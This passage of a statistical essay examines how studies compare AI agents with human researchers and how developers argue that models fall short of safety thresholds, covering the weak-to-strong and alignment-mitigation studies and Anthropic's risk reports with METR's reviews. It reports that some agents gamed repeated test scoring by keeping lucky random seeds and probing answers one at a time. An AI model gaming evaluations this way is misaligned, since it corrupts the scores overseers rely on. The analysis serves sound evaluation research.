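Fable 5's score may also be partly due to luck, since it is the best of 19. If 19 models all guessed independently on 92 pairs, they would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points, and the best of them would typically score about 60%. The actual scores average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, so there is little sign that any model did better than guessing. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which is some evidence that it did better than guessing. Baig and colleagues warn that the models are hard to rank because the interval for each spans roughly 10 points either way.

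The newer Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict one particular researcher's judgment. Its gap is therefore −26 points (interval −40 to −13), a shortfall of more than 10 points if the pairs are independent. When Baig and colleagues asked for its own judgment instead, it scored 62%, slightly more than Fable 5.

The human figure describes researchers who had already discussed the proposals with a colleague, which no model could do. On pairs selected in a similar way from different questions, agreement between researchers was 59% before the discussions and 79% afterwards. Nobody measured how often a researcher working alone would match the final answers, so the study can't show that models do worse than one. The researchers spent only 150 minutes on every 15 proposals, including the discussion. One of them supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, so the benchmark partly tests agreement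 with that person. Baig and colleagues note that the ten researchers may not represent the field and sometimes judged proposals outside their specialities.

Newer models scored about the same as older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest of the 19, scored higher (56%) than Opus 5, the newest. Seven models scored below 50%. The lowest score was 41%, but about one model in 19 would score that low by guessing. Weakness at judging proposals doesn't imply weakness at every kind of research judgment. Opus 5.5 outperformed the best experts on the experiment-planning tasks that Jaffe and Sherburn designed.

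An earlier part of the *TASTE* project could easily have led to a false claim of parity. Researchers compared paraphrased human-written proposals with AI-written ones and preferred the AI's about half the time, a result that would pass an equivalence test with enough ratings. But the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time, as they would if they were choosing at random. They were just as evenly split between proposals from Baig and colleagues' elaborate system and proposals from the same model without it. The comparison had no assay sensitivity, and Baig and colleagues attribute the even split mostly to noise.

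### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to supervise systems whose work they can't fully check. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor. Researchers train a stronger model on the weak model's answers, many of which are wrong, and try to get the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The score is the performance gap recovered:

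(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did not lower the strong model's final performance.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) compared AI agents with human researchers on this problem. The models had to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues concluded that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research is already practical.

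Taken at face value, the gap of +0.74 would make the agents superior, and therefore non-inferior at any margin. But a test also needs a standard error, and the human side consists of one team with one result. A single result, however carefully measured, gives no information about how much teams vary.

It is still possible to work out how much teams would have to vary for the gap to be unremarkable. Suppose that the results of comparable teams, human or AI, have a standard deviation of σ. The difference between one team of each kind then has a standard error of σ√2. At the one-sided 5% level, the gap is significant if

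0.74 > 1.645 × σ√2

which means that σ must be below about 0.32. At the 2.5% level, the limit is 0.27. For a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.10 at the 5% level, it is 0.36.

A standard deviation of 0.32 would be very large on a scale where most results lie between 0 and 1, because many teams would recover almost nothing and many others almost everything. The only direct evidence on variation comes from the agents. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. A second group of nine, without assigned directions, scored almost three times the human baseline, or a little under 0.7, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Two results about 0.3 apart suggest a standard deviation of about 0.2, which is within the limits above, but this estimate is very rough because it comes from only two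 groups, which had different instructions. The agents were probably better than most pairs of researchers would have been at the same job, but this conclusion depends on an assumption about how much human teams vary, on which the study has no data.

Because the gap is so large, a small study could provide such data. If σ were 0.30 and the true gap 0.74, a superiority test with four teams on each side would have about 80% power at the 2.5% level.

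Even with more teams, the comparison would be between different tasks, because the two researchers tuned methods that others had published while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The costs were closer, since the researchers' time comes to $16,800 at $150 an hour.

The agents' score is also the best of many attempts. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test data into practice data. Some agents exploited this by training models from many random starting points and keeping whichever happened to score best, or by changing one answer at a time and watching the score to learn which answer was correct. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries.

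A better check is to test the agents' methods on data they were not developed on. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to mathematics and coding problems, adjusting only their settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. So repeated scoring on the chat data does not fully explain the best method's advantage. But its lead over the human baseline on coding is only about 0.24, and a comparison with one team per side could establish that lead at the 5% level only if σ were below 0.10.

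Wen and colleagues tried one method at production scale, using it to train Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the results by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, although the research post gives it a score of 0.78 on the chat data, well below the 0.97. A gain within the noise doesn't show that the method is useless. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted too little information from the model, because they tried only one simple way of asking it for its preferences.

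Anthropic says the result is "certainly not a sign" that AI models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The team deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

### Reducing alignment failures

A later study compares agents with many more people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each behavior, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on the model and used the scores to propose better ones.

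A method's score on one benchmark is its improvement over the untrained model's result, divided by the largest improvement possible. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scores zero overall if at least one benchmark shows no improvement. It also scores zero if it fails a check for damage to the model's general abilities.

The human baseline consists of 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method but could not run it. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained the model with it three times. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

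A sign test suits a result of seven wins out of seven. If each side were equally likely to win each comparison, the agents would win all seven with probability (1/2)⁷, or about 0.008, so the result is significant even at the 2.5% level. The test treats the failures as a sample, which is necessary for a claim about alignment failures in general.

However, the agents were more likely to win each comparison even if the two sides' ideas were equally good, because their result is the best of roughly 150 methods per failure and the human result is the best of about four ideas. If all these scores came from the same distribution, the agents would have the highest score 97% of the time for each failure and would win all seven comparisons about 82% of the time. The methods were not really independent, since the agents built on one another's work, but the calculation shows that the sign test is weak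 evidence about the quality of a typical idea.

The researchers' ideas were also at a disadvantage because an agent whose method fails the check on general abilities can adjust it and try again, while the researchers never learned that theirs had failed. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. The agents won on all four failures with a valid human score, but that result has a p-value of 0.06.

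Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say their figure is biased upwards because it is a maximum over noisy scores, and they do not treat the result as a direct comparison because the researchers could not iterate. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. They add that their participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, and that people at leading laboratories may have better incentives and more resources and time.

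The result is still useful as a comparison of two ways to get a high benchmark score. A laboratory that has benchmarks can run 150 attempts and keep the best, and an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. The gains also carried over to a separate benchmark that the agents never saw, where their leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures, which would happen by chance about one time in 1,000. That shows that the methods work, but not that researchers given the same 48 hours of feedback would have done worse.

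Testing whether the agents have better ideas would require equal numbers of ideas and equal feedback. Researchers could, for example, compare the 30 human ideas with 30 that agents wrote without running anything. To test the whole research process, they would give several human teams the same computers, scoring system and time as the agents.

### Runs with and without human guidance

The same paper makes a claim that depends on finding no difference. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from one of the human ideas with 30 in which they chose their own direction. Both kinds of run covered the same seven failures and reached similar scores. Chen and colleagues concluded that current agents might not need guidance from experienced researchers.

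The claim that unguided runs score as well as guided ones is a claim of equivalence, or at least of non-inferiority. With 30 runs in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/30 + 1/30), or 0.26 standard deviations of the run scores. Even if the two averages were identical, the 90% interval would extend about 0.43 standard deviations to either side, so the comparison could rule out only differences larger than that. A difference test with this many runs would miss a true effect of half a standard deviation about half the time.

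That calculation ignores which failure each run addressed. Some failures are easier to fix than others, and comparing guided and unguided runs within each failure would remove that source of variation. If it accounts for half of the variance, the smallest effect the study could exclude falls to about 0.30 standard deviations, which is still above the conventional margin of 0.2. Without this adjustment, an equivalence test with that margin would need about 430 guided and 430 unguided runs for 80% power.

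A smaller experiment in the paper is much less precise. Chen and colleagues studied the failure in which a model complies with disguised harmful requests. They compared seven teams of agents that had no human idea, seven that shared one idea, and seven in which each of the five agents had a different idea. The unguided teams finished highest, but the intervals overlapped throughout. With seven teams of each kind, even identical averages would exclude only effects larger than about 0.95 standard deviations, so human guidance could have a large effect that this experiment would probably not detect.

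A separate observation gives a better reason to think the guidance made little difference. Teams with five different ideas started with a wider range of methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts, and all three kinds of team ended up mostly using one family. If the agents soon abandon their starting point, it can't affect the final score much. But in the weak-to-strong study, the group of agents with assigned directions did much better than the group without them. Those directions were deliberately vague and the agents were an older model, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

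Chen and colleagues also point out that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help at all. Guided and unguided agents both began with a survey of published research, nearly all of it presumably by people. For the deception failure, the best human idea and the agents' best method both relied mainly on training the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives otherwise.

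### A check that large losses can pass

The check on general abilities is a kind of non-inferiority test, since a method should pass only if the trained model is about as capable as the untrained one. Chen and colleagues tested these abilities with questions on academic knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. The null hypothesis is therefore that training did no harm, and a method passes unless that hypothesis is rejected.

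On the 200-prompt instruction-following test, the method chosen for each of the ten failures lowered the score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. All ten methods passed because, as Chen and colleagues explain, the check detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. They say it rules out a collapse but does not certify that the model's abilities are unchanged.

Requiring the two intervals not to overlap is even more lenient than an ordinary difference test. When both intervals have the same width, the scores must differ by about 1.4 times as much as a difference test would require. An ordinary test would have detected a drop of about 8 or 9 points, so it would probably have detected all five of the large drops. The ten results are also hard to attribute to chance. If the training had no effect, all ten scores would drop about one time in 1,000, or one time in 32 if the five different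 models that the agents trained count as the independent units.

A non-inferiority test would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the change to be above −δ, where δ is the largest acceptable loss. With 200 prompts, the standard error of the change is about 4.3 points. If δ were 5 points, a trained model would have to score at least 2 points higher than the untrained one to pass at the 5% level, so most harmless methods would fail. With about 930 prompts, a method that does no harm would have an 80% chance of passing.

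## When a developer must show that its AI falls short

To release a model without the stronger precautions in its safety policy, a developer may have to claim that the model is still worse than the experts. A failed non-inferiority test from a small study is weak evidence for this claim, because the test will often fail even if the model is as good as the experts. In the earlier example with ten AI runs, ten expert attempts and a margin of 0.15, an AI exactly as good as the experts would fail more than six times in ten.

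With a safety threshold, the more serious error is failing to detect that a model has reached it. The developer should therefore reverse the burden of proof by assuming that its model matches the experts and dropping the precautions only if the data contradict that assumption.

### The shortfall test

A shortfall test does this by exchanging the hypotheses of the non-inferiority test. The null hypothesis (H0) is that D ≥ −δ, so the AI is within the margin or better, and the alternative (H1) is that D < −δ. The test statistic is still

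t = (measured gap + δ) / SE

but the test now rejects H0 when t is below −1.645, for a 5% false positive rate in a large sample. A false positive here means declaring that the AI falls short when it does not.

In the 25-task example, with a gap of −3, a standard error of 4 and a margin of 5, t is 0.5. The p-value is 0.31 for non-inferiority and 0.69 for a shortfall. The two always add up to 1, so failing one test does not mean passing the other. Running both gives three possible verdicts, depending on where the 90% confidence interval lies relative to −5.

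| Verdict | 90% interval | Measured gap with 25 tasks | Measured gap with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity shown | Wholly above −5 | Above +1.6 | Above −3.4 |
| Undecided | Includes −5 | −11.6 to +1.6 | −6.6 to −3.4 |
| Shortfall shown | Wholly below −5 | Below −11.6 | Below −6.6 |

With 25 tasks, the study would have an 80% chance of showing a shortfall only if the AI were truly at least 15 points behind, three times the 5-point margin. Large shortfalls do occur, however. Claude Opus 5's result on *TASTE* would show a shortfall at a 10-point margin if the pairs of proposals were independent.

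A developer benefits from a wide margin when it wants to advertise parity, but from a narrow one when it wants to avoid precautions. With a margin of zero, an AI that reliably scores one point below the experts falls short. For a safety threshold, the margin should be the largest shortfall at which the model would still need the precautions.

Most of the biases that make unequal performers look equal now work against the developer by hiding a shortfall. The main danger is that the AI performs below its ability, for example because it has poor tools or refuses part of the task. On a test of speeding up a kernel, Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speedup takes an expert about 8 hours and a 300-fold speedup about 40. Claude Opus 4.6's best result was 190-fold with the company's standard software for running agents, equivalent to just under 8 hours of expert work, and 427-fold with an experimental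 version, equivalent to more than 40 hours.

Best-of-k scores exaggerate an AI's typical performance, which makes them a sensible precaution when a developer must show that its AI falls short. Anthropic ran each test of research ability 30 times and reported the highest score for most of the tests. If even the best of 30 runs is well below a typical expert's score, the case for a shortfall is stronger. Comparing the AI with the best of several expert attempts weakens the case, since an AI can score below the best attempt and still match the average expert.

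### What to do when the result is undecided

Small studies will usually be inconclusive, so a policy needs a rule for that case. Some of Anthropic's tests of biological risk have one. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the capability level in question, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more evaluation is needed. Opus 4.6's best of five runs scored 79% on one task and 90% on the other. Such thresholds are weak because they ignore the error in a score. The 79% could easily have been 82%, which would have counted towards ruling the capability level in.

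A more general rule weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the level. If the developer takes the precautions, it wastes their cost with probability 1 − p. If it does not, it suffers the cost of a miss with probability p. Precautions have the lower expected cost when

p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Act as if the level is reached when p exceeds |
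|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

This p is a Bayesian probability, so it needs a prior. With a flat prior, it equals the p-value of the shortfall test in simple cases. The 25-task study then gives a 69% probability that the AI is within the margin or better, so the developer should take the precautions even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm. A shortfall test at the 5% level corresponds to treating a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

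The rule also helps estimate how much further testing is worth. Suppose p is 20%, unnecessary precautions cost $10 million and a miss costs $90 million. The expected cost is $8 million with precautions and $18 million without, so the developer should take precautions for now. A study that settled the question would be worth up to $8 million. In the earlier sample-size example, even the tightest margin required only about $218,000 of expert time, plus the cost of writing the tasks.

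People will disagree about the costs, and the developer is not a neutral judge of them, because it pays for a false alarm itself while much of the harm from a miss falls on others. If the developer in this example counted only a tenth of the $90 million, it would not act until p exceeded 53%. This is a reason for someone outside the company to set or review the cut-off.

### A survey of 16 employees

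In February 2026, Anthropic had to argue that Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The automated tests could no longer rule out that ability, because the model had passed the cut-offs on most of them. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who judged whether better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

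Eleven of them initially answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do it. Several of the five who thought replacement likely or already possible also gave answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

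However, Anthropic told METR, which reviewed the report, that one of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate count is 15 people who answered no and one missing answer.

If a share s of all such employees would answer yes, the chance that 16 picked at random all answer no is (1 − s)¹⁶. This chance falls to 5% when s is 17%, so 17% is the 95% upper bound for zero yes answers out of 16. The table gives the bound for other ways of counting.

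| Count | Yes answers | 95% upper bound on the share |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported it | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the missing answer | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting the missing answer as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Initial answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Leaving out the missing answer changes the result little, though counting it as a yes changes it rather more. The follow-up matters most because Anthropic went back only to the people whose answers pointed towards the threshold, which meant the number of yes answers could fall but not rise. Nobody knows whether any of the other 11 had also misunderstood the question.

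Even the 17% is only a bound on the share of employees who believe the model could replace a researcher, not the probability that it could. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would still have counted no one as believing it. Under the cost rule, 50% is the right threshold only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is nine times worse, Anthropic needed to know whether the probability was below 10%, and these answers can't distinguish 5% from 45%.

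Anthropic was open about much of this uncertainty. The system card placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where it was hard to cleanly rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic in effect treated this undecided result as though the model had reached it, by releasing the model under the security standard that the threshold would have required and writing the required report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. But the *Risk Report* used the same evidence to rate the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", which requires much more than an undecided result.

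### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades each objection by how much it affects the conclusion. METR considered the sample of 16 and the selective follow-up minor issues. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five.

The survey's framing was another minor issue. METR thought it could lead employees to understate what the model could do, because the title mentioned the safety level the answers would help rule in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

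METR graded several other problems as significant. The answer options were too coarse, and METR's own randomised trials of developer productivity had made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. METR also wanted an explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, since Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for them. METR's original review listed another significant problem, that the missing answer was counted as a no. METR removed this point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

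METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the *Risk Report* had been its only evidence. But by the time METR finished its review, Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated any risky field of science, and METR's own tests suggested that it could not.

This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it became available only after the release. A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the public can find out whether it is dangerous. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion, but it does not support using this kind of survey to reach it.

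For future surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option such as "less than 1%" or letting respondents enter any percentage. If employees answered in percentages, the developer could compare their answers directly with a cut-off from the cost rule, though the answers would still be only as good as their judgment.

### Fixed cut-offs and gaming

Critics of numerical thresholds argue that developers can game a fixed cut-off. A company can test its model with weak tools, or change the cut-off when a model gets close. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, predicts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore it.

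Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the weapons threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The new threshold is harder to reach, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may already give attackers significant help.

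Changing a cut-off can also leave the result unaffected. In a trial where experts planned the reconstruction of a virus with AI help, Anthropic first treated an average below 4.5 critical errors as an important warning sign, then lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the result was the same either way. Reporting the result under both cut-offs, as Anthropic's figures allow here, lets readers see whether a change made a difference.

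Without a cut-off, the developer has even more freedom. Before the survey, Anthropic had not decided how many yes answers would count against the model, beyond expecting "many" across most parts of the company, so it would have been hard to say whether five out of 16 counted as many.

The better protection is to decide in advance on the cut-off and what follows from each result, and to compare the cut-off with a confidence interval. On 45 hard software problems, for example, Anthropic's cut-off was a 50% success rate and Opus 4.6 averaged 47%. If those problems are a sample of a larger set, the standard error could be as high as 7 points, which leaves it unclear whether the model's success rate on the larger set is below 50%. On a set of research tasks, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 against a cut-off of 0.60. Anthropic had set that cut-off so that a lower score would rule out the model having an entry-level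 researcher's ability, while a higher one would only call for closer scrutiny. The score therefore removed one piece of evidence that the model falls short, without showing that it matches such a researcher.

### Test scores and real jobs

Another objection is that the thresholds are about replacing people in their jobs, and no test covers a whole job. This is a serious problem for a claim of parity, because an AI could match researchers on every test and still fail at something nobody tested. It is less serious for a claim of shortfall, because a model that clearly fails at one essential part of the job can't fully replace the person who does it. Anthropic's staff said Opus 4.6 fell short on two such parts: managing its own work on ambiguous week-long tasks, and understanding the organisation's priorities.

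However, the developer must not search for a weakness after seeing the results. As with superiority tests on many kinds of task, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of tests. A developer that tests 20 parts of a job would have to test each at the 0.25% level to keep the overall risk below 5%.

Tests can also resemble the job more closely. For the August report, Anthropic used CoBench, a set of solved technical problems that had come up inside the company. A model's score is the share of problems whose underlying cause it finds, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Mowshowitz reports that the best internal model scored 62.8%, and that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

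Sampling error is unlikely to explain a 22-point difference, since about 15 independent problems would be enough to show that the model's true score is below 85%. The 85% figure is more doubtful, because it is Anthropic's judgment. If the right figure were 65%, we couldn't tell from the same score whether the model falls short unless the set contained well over a thousand problems.

Anthropic still claims that its newer models fall short, writing in its September 2026 system card that Mythos 5.1 "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Such claims are getting harder to test. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detect improvements, and Kinniment and colleagues find that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

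### Acceleration before parity

The strongest practical objection is that a model can be dangerous without matching the experts, which METR raised as a significant issue in its review of the February report. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the AI replacing the researchers. The survey results are some evidence of this. In the end, none of the employees said that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level colleague, but their median estimate was that it had doubled their productivity.

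A shortfall test can't resolve this objection because it doesn't measure the speed of progress. A policy needs a separate threshold for that, such as the doubling criterion in Anthropic's current policy. The same three verdicts apply to speed, with a factor of 2 in place of −δ.

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which was the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

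The review was part of a larger METR study that used Anthropic's internal data to assess the speed of the company's research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated the pace had roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

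The interval includes 2, so the verdict is undecided. But an estimate of about 2 implies a roughly even chance that the true figure is above 2. Under the rule that weighs false alarms against misses, that chance is enough to act on unless a false alarm is worse.

Anthropic wrote in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, which Mowshowitz (2026) also disputed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. According to Zinner, Anthropic declared the threshold met a day after that release.
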